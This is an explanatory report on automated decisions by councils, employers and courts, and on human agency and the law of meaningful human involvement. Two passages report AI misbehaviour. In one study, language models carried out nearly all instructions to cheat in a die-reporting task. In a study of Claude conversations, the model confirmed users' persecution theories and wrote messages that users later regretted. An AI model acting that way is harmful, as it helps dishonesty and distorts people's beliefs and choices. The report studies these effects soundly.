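Huq also takes seriously the worry that automation removes a limit on state power. Human decisions take up someone's time, which limits how often the state can act against people. When machines decide, each further use of power takes almost no extra effort, so a city can fine every driver who stops for a minute. Huq accepts this as a possible reason to keep people involved in some areas, but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would do much to address it.

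### A right to a good machine

Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In the narrow statistical sense, a score is well calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the claims that score 70 are ineligible. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and equality. The affected person could complain that the instrument is bad, and auditors would test it, but she would have no general right to have a person decide her case again.

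Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq says we should ask whether the system was flawed, which its error in her case does not prove. Criminal trials also convict some innocent people. If everyone like Taylor can appeal to a human, so can people who were rightly refused, and officials will believe some of them. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who appeal against low grades that their children deserved.

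The council's figures show how this could happen. About 200 of the 1,000 claims that its original system marks "refuse" come from entitled tenants. If all 1,000 claimants appeal and officers judge 70 per cent of the appeals correctly, they approve the claims of 140 entitled tenants and wrongly pay 240 other people. The number of wrong decisions then rises from 200 to 300. If the officers are right 85 per cent of the time, it falls to 150.

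Counting mistakes treats them all as equal, however. If leaving an entitled family without rent money is more than about 1.7 times as bad as paying someone who doesn't qualify, even the less accurate officers do more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of the appeals. Huq is right that wrong payments also have victims, because the money could have gone to someone else, but the two kinds of error are rarely equally bad.

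The comparison with criminal trials also seems weak, because even a court that convicts an innocent person has heard the defence. Taylor was refused before anyone had heard her side, and she had information that would have settled the matter. Huq proposes building the missing information into the system, which is sensible but mainly helps later applicants.

Huq would not use machine decisions where there is too little data, where there is no measurable outcome to predict, or where the decision is ethical. But he presents these as technical limits, and machines can do far more now than they could in 2020. If a person should decide a prison sentence even when a model can weigh the moral considerations well, the reason has to come from one of the arguments he rejects.

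### What people say when researchers ask

Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about imaginary automated decisions that all went badly for the person concerned, such as a refused loan, a missed promotion and a frozen bank account. Participants thought aloud, then rated their agreement with statements such as "The decision-making process was fair" on a five-point scale. Many disliked the lack of human contact, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Several objected to judging a person by statistics about others. But some accepted a refusal if the person could have acted differently, and one thought it made no sense to call a computer fair or unfair.

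The researchers then ran two online studies, with 325 and 65 people, to test four ways of explaining a decision. The type of explanation made little difference to people who saw only one type. When people saw all four for the same decision, they tended to rate it least fair when the explanation was that a similar customer had turned out badly. Ratings of the process and of whether the person deserved the outcome were closely correlated (0.69, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

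These studies provide less evidence about dignity than the paper's title suggests. Questions about respectful treatment confused people in early tests, so the researchers left those questions out of the ratings. No participant rated a human decision for comparison, and some of the complaints, such as the one about statistics, could apply equally to a bank manager's decision.

Chen and colleagues did make that comparison. Their American participants read about John Smith, who either loses a dispute over a $2,500 camera, is denied bail on a drugs charge, or gets the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

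People rated the human proceedings as fairer. But a hearing raised the ratings of both human and algorithmic proceedings, even though a hearing before the algorithm meant talking to a computer that transcribed what John said. People rated an algorithm that gave him a hearing about as fair as a human who didn't. That comparison is not like for like, but it matters in practice because many real claimants never get to speak to anyone.

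An experiment in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people thought less of an identical assessment when they believed that an algorithm had made it. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022), an experiment on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, found that participants gave the highest fairness ratings to people who used an algorithm's assessment but stayed heavily involved, and lower ratings to people who decided without one.

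### Why a preference is not yet a right

If the tenant has a right to a human decision, the council must provide one even when it is expensive and most residents don't care. The council need only weigh a preference against other considerations. Some claimants might prefer an officer of their own religion, for example, but that preference would not oblige the council to provide one.

The preference for a human judge can also rest on mistaken beliefs. An exploratory analysis by Chen and colleagues suggests that people rated human judges as fairer mostly because they thought them more accurate and thorough, and less because they felt that the person being judged had a voice or was understood. If that is right, good evidence that the machine makes fewer mistakes could remove much of the preference. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review on Huq's article, predicts that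 the public may eventually call for AI to make government decisions. Huq suspects that what seems dehumanising today will seem ordinary to our children.

A right would need a reason that still held after such a change of opinion. The arguments from dignity, reasons, discretion and legitimacy are meant to provide one, and they would apply even to a tenant who had never thought about the question. The surveys are still useful to a council. People may be more willing to obey decisions they think are fair, although Huq notes that researchers have recently challenged the evidence for this. If a short hearing makes a refusal easier to accept and costs little, the council has a good reason to offer one whether or not anyone has a right to it.

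### A fine, a claim and a sentence

The four arguments have different force in different cases:

| Argument | Parking fine based on a photograph | Refused housing-benefit claim | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Weak, because the photograph is evidence about this car | Strong if a score decides, weak if a savings rule does | Strong, because the sentence blames a particular person |
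| Reasons | Software can give the reason | Software can cite a rule, but nobody can justify a refusal by score alone | The judge must defend a moral judgment |
| Discretion | Needed on appeal | Needed before the tenant misses her rent | Needed in every case |
| Legitimacy | Elected people must approve the rule | Elected people must approve the rule and any threshold | The law gives the power to a judge |

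Software can issue parking fines, but a driver who was fined for stopping because her passenger was having a heart attack needs a person who can cancel the fine. She loses little by waiting a few weeks for that decision.

How the housing-benefit claim should be decided depends on the ground for refusal. If the tenant's savings are over the limit, software can refuse the claim and give the reason, provided she can quickly reach a person with the power to make an exception. If the council suspects that she forged her tenancy agreement, it is accusing her of wrongdoing and needs evidence about that agreement, not just a high score. The Pope's list of life, freedom and force doesn't clearly include housing benefit, though a family facing eviction might think it should.

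All four arguments apply to the prison sentence, which also takes away someone's freedom. In the manslaughter story that Chen and colleagues used, John waves a gun during a bank robbery and a clerk in poor health dies of a heart attack. The sentence can range from five to fifteen years, depending on the crime, his character and the stress he was under. No record of past cases can establish how much he deserves to suffer for a death he didn't intend. A judge could still use a model to see what others received for similar crimes, which might narrow the gaps that opened after 2005. But the judge should choose the number of years and explain the choice to John in court.

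## Human agency

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own aims and judgements and to act on them effectively. A tenant uses it when she decides to leave a damp flat, works out what rent she could afford with housing benefit, and moves. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly as the capacity to act intentionally, make informed choices, exert meaningful control and influence events.

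Agency is easily confused with autonomy, control and discretion. Autonomy concerns whether a person's aims and judgements are her own. A tenant who has thought hard about where to live, but whose claim sits unread for six months, has autonomy but very little agency. Control is the power to determine what something does. An officer who can stop any refusal letter controls the letters, even if she only stops the ones her manager tells her to. Discretion is permission to choose between outcomes, such as accepting or rejecting a late claim. It comes with a job, and an officer can hold it for years without forming her own view of any file.

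Software can increase one person's agency while reducing another's. If a council lets its officers depart from the rules on payments to tenants whenever they see fit, the officers can act on their own judgement more often, but tenants can no longer work out in advance whether they will be paid. Asking whether a system preserves human agency therefore makes little sense without specifying whose agency is meant.

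### The person who decides

People who hand a task to software usually get more done. They may also get things done that they would not do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a die. Participants watched ten rolls in private and reported each result, earning one US cent per point. Honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and claiming a six every time earns 60. Some of the 597 people in the first study reported the rolls themselves, while the rest had to let a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways:

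| Who reports, and how | What the participant does | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | States which number to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

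In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate to a machine. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study, so the cheating was not just a reaction to being made to delegate.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people wanting the extra money but not wanting to see themselves as dishonest. Participants who write rules have to spell out the lie, for example "if the die shows 1, report 6", whereas those who turn a dial towards profit can leave the false report to the machine, collect the money and tell themselves that they only asked for a good result. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, at least for the training examples, because most people in a separate group correctly predicted what a machine would do with each set.

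A human assistant might also refuse to cheat. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether they were meant for a person or a machine. In this study and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human assistants carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. In the die-rolling task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of such instructions. Those models are old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But the results in the table don't depend on how a language model behaves, because they come from how people gave their instructions.

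The die game involved only a few cents and had no obvious victim, but the same mechanism could easily operate in an office. A manager who asks a software firm to "cut losses from fraud" may get a model that refuses 200 entitled tenants, something she would probably never order in writing. She gets a larger cut in losses without having judged how the model achieves it. The council could make her state how many entitled tenants she is willing to refuse, which would put her in a position closer to that of the people who had to write out the rules.

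### The affected person

The tenant's agency depends partly on whether she can do anything to change the result. If the rule is a published savings limit, she can check it before she applies. If her score is high because she moved house twice last year, she can do nothing about it now. She can do just as little if an officer refuses her on a hunch.

She may also use AI herself. If a chatbot explains the refusal letter and she then sends the missing payslip, the chatbot has made her better able to get what she wants. The effect is harder to judge when people ask an AI what they should believe or want, because they are both making the decision with a system's help and affected by the decision.

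Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harm of this kind in conversations with Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might persuade them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above wildlife when that isn't their real view, or draft a public comment that misstates their position. A navigator who uses GPS and forgets how to steer by the stars is no more disempowered under this definition, because losing a skill doesn't count by itself. Nor does deferring to someone, as patients often do to doctors.

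A transcript seldom reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models rated this potential in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude emphatically confirmed users' theories that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Severe ratings for potential to distort value judgements and for potential to distort actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

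About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those on software development. The researchers also found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, making remarks like "it wasn't me".

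These numbers probably understate how many people are affected. They are rates per conversation, and a regular user has many conversations a year. Someone who regrets taking advice may also never return to the chat to say so. The ratings are rough. Claude's rating was within one step of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to reduce their agency. That may be because people like to defer, or because they like to hear that they are right. Either way, a company that trains its models on user approval could end up reducing its customers' agency.

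### A public that governs itself

A public exercises agency when its members can form views about how to live together and get their institutions to act on them. The philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that government by algorithm endangers this. In outline, his argument is:

1. Public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it.
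2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making.

Danaher modelled his argument on David Estlund's work on rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if political questions have better and worse answers, and some people are better at finding them, being right doesn't give them authority over others. Danaher worries that algorithms strengthen the temptation to put the best decision-makers in charge, because they may outperform every expert while nobody can follow how they do it.

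Someone who cares mainly about results will reject the first premise. Few people understand how a medicines regulator weighs a drug trial, and most are content as long as the drugs work. But the regulator's staff can explain their reasoning to a parliament that can replace them, so the example shows only that not everyone has to understand everything.

The second premise, that algorithms are harder to follow than what they replace, may not always hold. Few tenants ever took part in writing the housing-benefit rules, and an officer's private habits can be as obscure as any model. Software might even help by explaining the rules to people who would never read them. This is a fair point about simple systems, but it is less reassuring when a system is so complex that no one can check whether its explanation is true.

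Danaher considers two responses and doubts both. Keeping algorithms out of government would lose their benefits. Accommodating them, for instance through human review or by improving people's own abilities, may not restore enough understanding. He seems too pessimistic if the public only needs to understand and be able to change a system's aims and limits, not each calculation. Councillors can debate a threshold of 70 without knowing how the model reached a score of 72. Debate would be harder if the system also chose the aims.

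### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies argued about a much larger version of this question in November 2026. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that people inside Anthropic commonly favoured giving some decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more intelligent than people). According to her sources, some employees think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. They reason that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI demonstrably prevents disasters or cures diseases better than any person. Supporters compare this to letting cars drive themselves once they are safer than human drivers.

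Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not be okay with a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said people must stay in control as systems become more capable (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Neither man named Anthropic. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree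 on such limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he too called AI governing society "a terrible idea", and that he described his view of automating tasks as mixed. He thinks automating tasks can save lives, but that some uses may need to slow or stop, for example if people need time to adapt to job losses or if AI builds the next AI systems too autonomously. He also accused rival executives of repeating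 slogans about human control without building anything different.

Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the denial is consistent with Amodei's public record. He also considers the Axios framing uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write code already lets it make some decisions. But he thinks no AI company has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI, and that not building it is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad.

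None of the executives publicly defends government by AI, so their stated positions are closer than the headlines suggest. Amodei's distinction also works well for clear cases. A car that drives to an address the passenger chose has completed a task, while software with the final say over a council's budget is governing. But many completed tasks can add up to government. If software scores the claims, proposes next year's threshold, drafts the budget and writes the report that councillors use to judge all of this, they may approve every step and still have no idea what would happen if they said no. Danaher's point about understanding applies here even though the councillors never handed anything over.

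### Nine thousand decisions worth giving up

Still, people need not keep every decision they can. Suppose again that, without software, the officers spend half an hour on every claim and pay nearly all of the 9,000 straightforward ones. If software pays those instead, the officers have five hours for each of the other 1,000, enough to phone a landlord, visit the flat and help a tenant find a missing payslip.

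The officers now make a tenth as many decisions, but they are better able to achieve their aim of getting the money to the people entitled to it. Viberg and colleagues similarly say that automating some tasks, even without human oversight, can increase teachers' agency by freeing time for other work. Tenants with doubtful claims can explain their case to an officer who has time to listen, and the others get their rent money sooner. The councillors lose no agency as long as they set the threshold and can change it.

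Random checks on the claims that the software pays would also keep the officers in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long reliance on automation erodes the skills that oversight needs. The gain also depends on what the council does with the 4,500 hours it saves. If it dismisses nine officers in ten, those who remain will still have only half an hour for each doubtful claim, so nobody will visit the flat.

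## Meaningful human involvement in a single decision

Meaningful human involvement is the legal test of whether a person, and not only a system, took a particular decision. Two council officers might sign identical letters refusing a tenant's doubtful claim, one after half an hour's review and the other after thirty seconds. Lawmakers in Europe and California have had to settle whether both officers made a decision. If an officer's involvement meets the test, the refusal is treated as an ordinary decision by an official. Otherwise it is an automated decision, which places extra duties on the council and in some cases makes the refusal unlawful.

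### From French courtrooms to Article 22

France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from resting a decision solely on automated processing if it involved an assessment of someone's behaviour. A European directive of 1995 extended the idea beyond courts. The EU then put it into Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, sets out this history and the three conditions that must all hold before Article 22 applies:

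1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using someone's data to evaluate them or predict something about them).
3. It has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, so the council's refusals meet the last condition. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of similarly significant effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. Even when all three conditions hold, an organisation may still automate the decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The organisation must then provide safeguards, such as a way to reach a human.

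Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines adopted in 2017, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement must be meaningful to take a decision outside the article, so a decision is still covered if the reviewer rubber-stamps every score. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", under which one click from an employee would be enough to avoid Article 22. Although the article is worded as a right, the authorities also read it as a ban, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains.

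Two companies could still try to split the decision between them. A credit agency can say it only supplies a score, while the bank that buys the score says its own employee decided. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a score can itself be an automated decision when the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore cover the agency as well as the lender.

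The ruling could also apply to the firm that built the council's model. Suppose the council were in the EU, the firm ran the model on its own computers, and officers refused nearly everyone whose score was 70 or more. The firm would then probably be making automated decisions about tenants it has no dealings with, even if it considers itself a software supplier. The ruling sets no threshold for "strongly", so the answer would be much less clear if officers went against the score in one case in five.

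### The Uber fine

The most expensive recent case under Article 22 involved no human reviewer. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and customer ratings. When it flagged suspected fraud or low ratings, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

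The Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 after finding that it had made unlawful automated decisions and told drivers too little about them, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, had taken complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator, and the case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. Uber has stopped both violations but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

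*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the fine, decided on 21 August 2026, is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half the legal maximum. The regulator's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a person should first have looked at the decisions to block drivers.

The case shows that a temporary suspension can be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. This matters to any company that freezes accounts before investigating, as banks do when they suspect fraud. But the case reveals little about what a reviewer must do, because the regulator found no reviewer whose work it could assess. If Uber had paid someone to click "confirm" on every deactivation, the regulator would have had to decide whether that counted as human involvement. The fine also doesn't show how heavily the regulator penalised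 the lack of a reviewer, because the published decision doesn't divide the sum between the automated decisions and the poor information.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would have changed Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have loosened the contract exception. At present, someone refused a loan by software can argue that automation wasn't necessary for the contract because an employee could have read the application. Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would not prevent the lender from automating.

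The member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, have resisted the first of these changes. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the restructuring. A later Council draft from May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but appears to keep the looser contract exception.

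Article 22 is unchanged for now. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), but negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft (MLex, 2026, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*). Rudl (2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*) expects Parliament's position in February.

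The contract exception matters most to lenders, insurers and employers. It would make little difference to a housing-benefit claim, because a council pays benefit under a statute, not a contract with the tenant. The exception also wouldn't change what a reviewer has to do for a decision to count as human.

### The United Kingdom's version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles don't apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This test was previously in regulators' guidance and is now in the legislation.

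The default has also changed, so British organisations may now automate significant decisions as long as they provide safeguards. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. An organisation can automate these decisions with the person's explicit consent. Without consent, there must be a substantial public interest, and the decision must be either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law.

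So rubber-stamping an automated refusal can make it unlawful in the EU, while in Britain it often means only that the organisation owes the person safeguards it didn't provide. The council may face more serious consequences, because housing-benefit files often mention a disability or an illness, and a refusal that draws on that information falls under Article 22B.

The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person whose involvement is meaningful should:

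- review the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. The officer with thirty seconds per file probably has the authority and may have had the training. She fails the last criterion because she has no time to read the file.

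A decision can also lack human involvement because nobody looks at the case before it takes effect, even if someone had the power to intervene. An officer may have 48 hours to stop each refusal letter, but if she never opens the tenant's file, nobody has been involved in that refusal. A right of appeal doesn't change this. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's software sets a customer's credit limit, and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO regards the original decision as lacking meaningful human involvement.

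It also warns that profiling makes review harder, because reviewers may be unable to explain or challenge a complex profile. The council's officer could see that a tenant scored 72 without knowing what in the file produced that score. If she finds nothing wrong with the payslips, she has to choose between her own reading and a score she can't check.

This guidance is still a draft. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still described the guidance as forthcoming, along with a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The criteria could therefore change, but the requirement that involvement be meaningful will remain unless Parliament amends the law again.

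### What employers thought they were doing

The ICO had already dealt with more than 30 employers while looking at how they use software to sort job applications, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to look at a dashboard of scores and choose by hand which candidates went forward.

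The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes managers who faced large numbers of applications and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Some rubber-stamped the rejection of these candidates, while others didn't intervene at all. The report also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals said they automated rejections entirely.

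The employers may have believed what they said. A manager who carefully compares twenty strong applications makes many decisions and may feel that she ran the process, but she made none about the other 400 people. This is a particular risk when a system ranks people, because the ranking also determines whose applications the reviewer gets to.

The ICO said that employers can either make sure someone is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. The second option may be more honest for an employer with thousands of applicants and three hiring managers. It also removes the incentive to pretend that a manager decided, which gives the employer an excuse to leave rejected candidates without the safeguards.

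### A glance, a log, a sample and a designer

In one of the ICO's case studies, software marks each applicant red, amber or green and shows a manager the applicant's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, may read some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated. Her training and her power to advance a red candidate don't make her involvement meaningful, because she used neither.

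Whether the manager's involvement is meaningful probably depends on what she considers, not on how long she looks. If the job requires a driving licence and she sees at once that a candidate marked red has none, she has found a reason in the application itself, and two seconds were enough. If she took in only the colour, looking at it for another minute would add nothing.

The case also shows that one process can produce both kinds of decision. A person assesses the green candidates, while the red ones are decided by score alone, so those with the most to lose from a wrong score receive the least human attention. The council's officers read only the refusals, but the ICO counts the approval of a benefit as a legal effect too, so a tenant whose automated award is too low has the same claim to safeguards as one who is refused.

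In another example, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. The HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful human involvement, even though the evidence of lateness came entirely from a machine. The manager still has to decide what to do about it. She might know that the car park was shut that week, or that the employee was caring for a sick parent and had told his supervisor.

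That reasoning works only if the manager might decide not to send a warning. If she has sent one after every flag for five years, her review only checks that the system counted correctly. She may still satisfy the ICO's criteria on paper, since she reads the data, understands it and has the authority to hold back. An assessor would need to look at her past decisions, and at a few employees with good excuses, to find out whether she ever uses that authority.

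An officer who spot-checks a random 100 of the council's 1,000 refusals has been involved in those 100 decisions, but no one has been involved in the other 900. The ICO therefore says that ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient. The checks might still reveal that the model is often wrong about self-employed people, but that is oversight of the system, which the EU's AI Act covers under a separate duty.

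The ICO says that designing or building a system doesn't count as meaningful involvement, because it happens long before any decision about a real person and can't change a specific outcome. Only typing in the data doesn't count either. The designer is the harder case, because whoever set the council's threshold at 70 arguably had more influence over the tenant's refusal than the officer who signed it.

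This is hard to reconcile with how the ICO treats simple rules. If a shop decides which payment cards to accept and its till rejects the others, the rejection is, under the draft guidance, the shop's own decision, which the till merely applies. A person's choice at the design stage therefore counts as the decision when the rule leaves nothing to evaluate, but not when the system then assesses someone.

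This distinction makes some sense, because an official who writes a savings limit into the software knows what it will do to anyone above the limit, while an official who picks a threshold of 70 doesn't know which tenants will score 72 or why. But the distinction could leave a tenant worse off. If software refuses her under the savings limit, the council might argue that the system made no decision and that Articles 22A to 22D don't apply. Yet if some of the money belongs to her disabled sister, calling the refusal a human decision doesn't mean that anyone considered whether that money should count. An employer could make the same argument as the council about software that sends a warning after every third late arrival.

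### Two rules from California

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Human involvement, as the rules define it, requires a person who knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision. That person must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Under the rules, a business whose employees do less than this has used the technology to replace human decision-making.

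California's definition is close to the ICO's draft but more explicitly links the reviewer's authority to their analysis. The ICO's draft requires the reviewer to have authority and to take the relevant data into account, which a careless employer could treat as separate requirements. California requires the reviewer to have the authority to act on what the analysis shows. A manager who needs two directors to sign a form before overriding the software would struggle to meet that requirement.

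The state's other rule, a statute called the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), covers discipline and dismissal. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), which draws on law firms' analyses, explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer who "primarily relies" on one must have a human reviewer corroborate the output with supporting information, such as a manager's evaluation, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

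This changes what happens when a reviewer is unsure. The council's officer can let a refusal stand because nothing in the file clearly contradicts the score. Under a rule like SB 947's, she could not rely on the score unless something else supported the refusal. That seems an improvement for the person affected by the decision.

Amazon's warehouses show why the supporting information matters. In 2018 an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system tracked workers' productivity and generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". The company had dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year at a Baltimore site with some 2,500. Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. That power wouldn't be enough under SB 947, because someone would have to find supporting evidence.

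SmarterArticles raises the concern that reviewers will check the machine's output against the machine's own numbers. If a score is low because a worker's scanner was idle for 40 minutes, the scanner log will confirm the idle time but won't show that she was helping a colleague who had fainted. A witness might mention this, but a reviewer who already has a matching log has little reason to look for one.

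Enforcement may also be weak. Penalties go up to $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the act, so they depend on the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor. An employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that the software was only one factor. Workers will find this hard to disprove because they receive notice only after the employer has used the system on them, and only if the employer accepts that it relied primarily on the software.

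### A reviewer's own view

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a more demanding standard in a report of 14 September 2026. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view. The government doesn't have to adopt these recommendations.

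Neither the ICO's five criteria nor California's three include independence. An officer can satisfy all of them even if she sees the score before reading the file. SB 947 practically requires this order, since the reviewer starts from an output and looks for information that supports it. The council could get closer to the committee's standard by hiding the score until the officer has read the file and written down what she would do. At half an hour per file, this would take 500 hours a year for the 1,000 claims marked "refuse".

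With that exception, the tests all depend on what the reviewer did in the particular case, not just on whether they signed off, and call for the reviewer to consider more than the bare output. It also matters under each test whether the reviewer's disagreement can change the result. An organisation that gives its reviewers no time, no case file or no real power to disagree will struggle to meet any of them.

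None of them measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose two officers each review the same 1,000 claims marked "refuse", about 200 of which come from entitled tenants. Both officers have the same training and authority, and half an hour per claim. One finds 150 of the 200 mistakes and the other finds ten. Both have been meaningfully involved in every decision, but the second officer leaves 140 more entitled tenants without help with their rent.

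This is less of a flaw than it appears, because the tests concern who made the decision, not how well they made it. A judge who reads every page and gets the case wrong has still decided it. But organisations and politicians often present human involvement as protection against a faulty system, and passing the legal test is poor evidence that it provides this protection.

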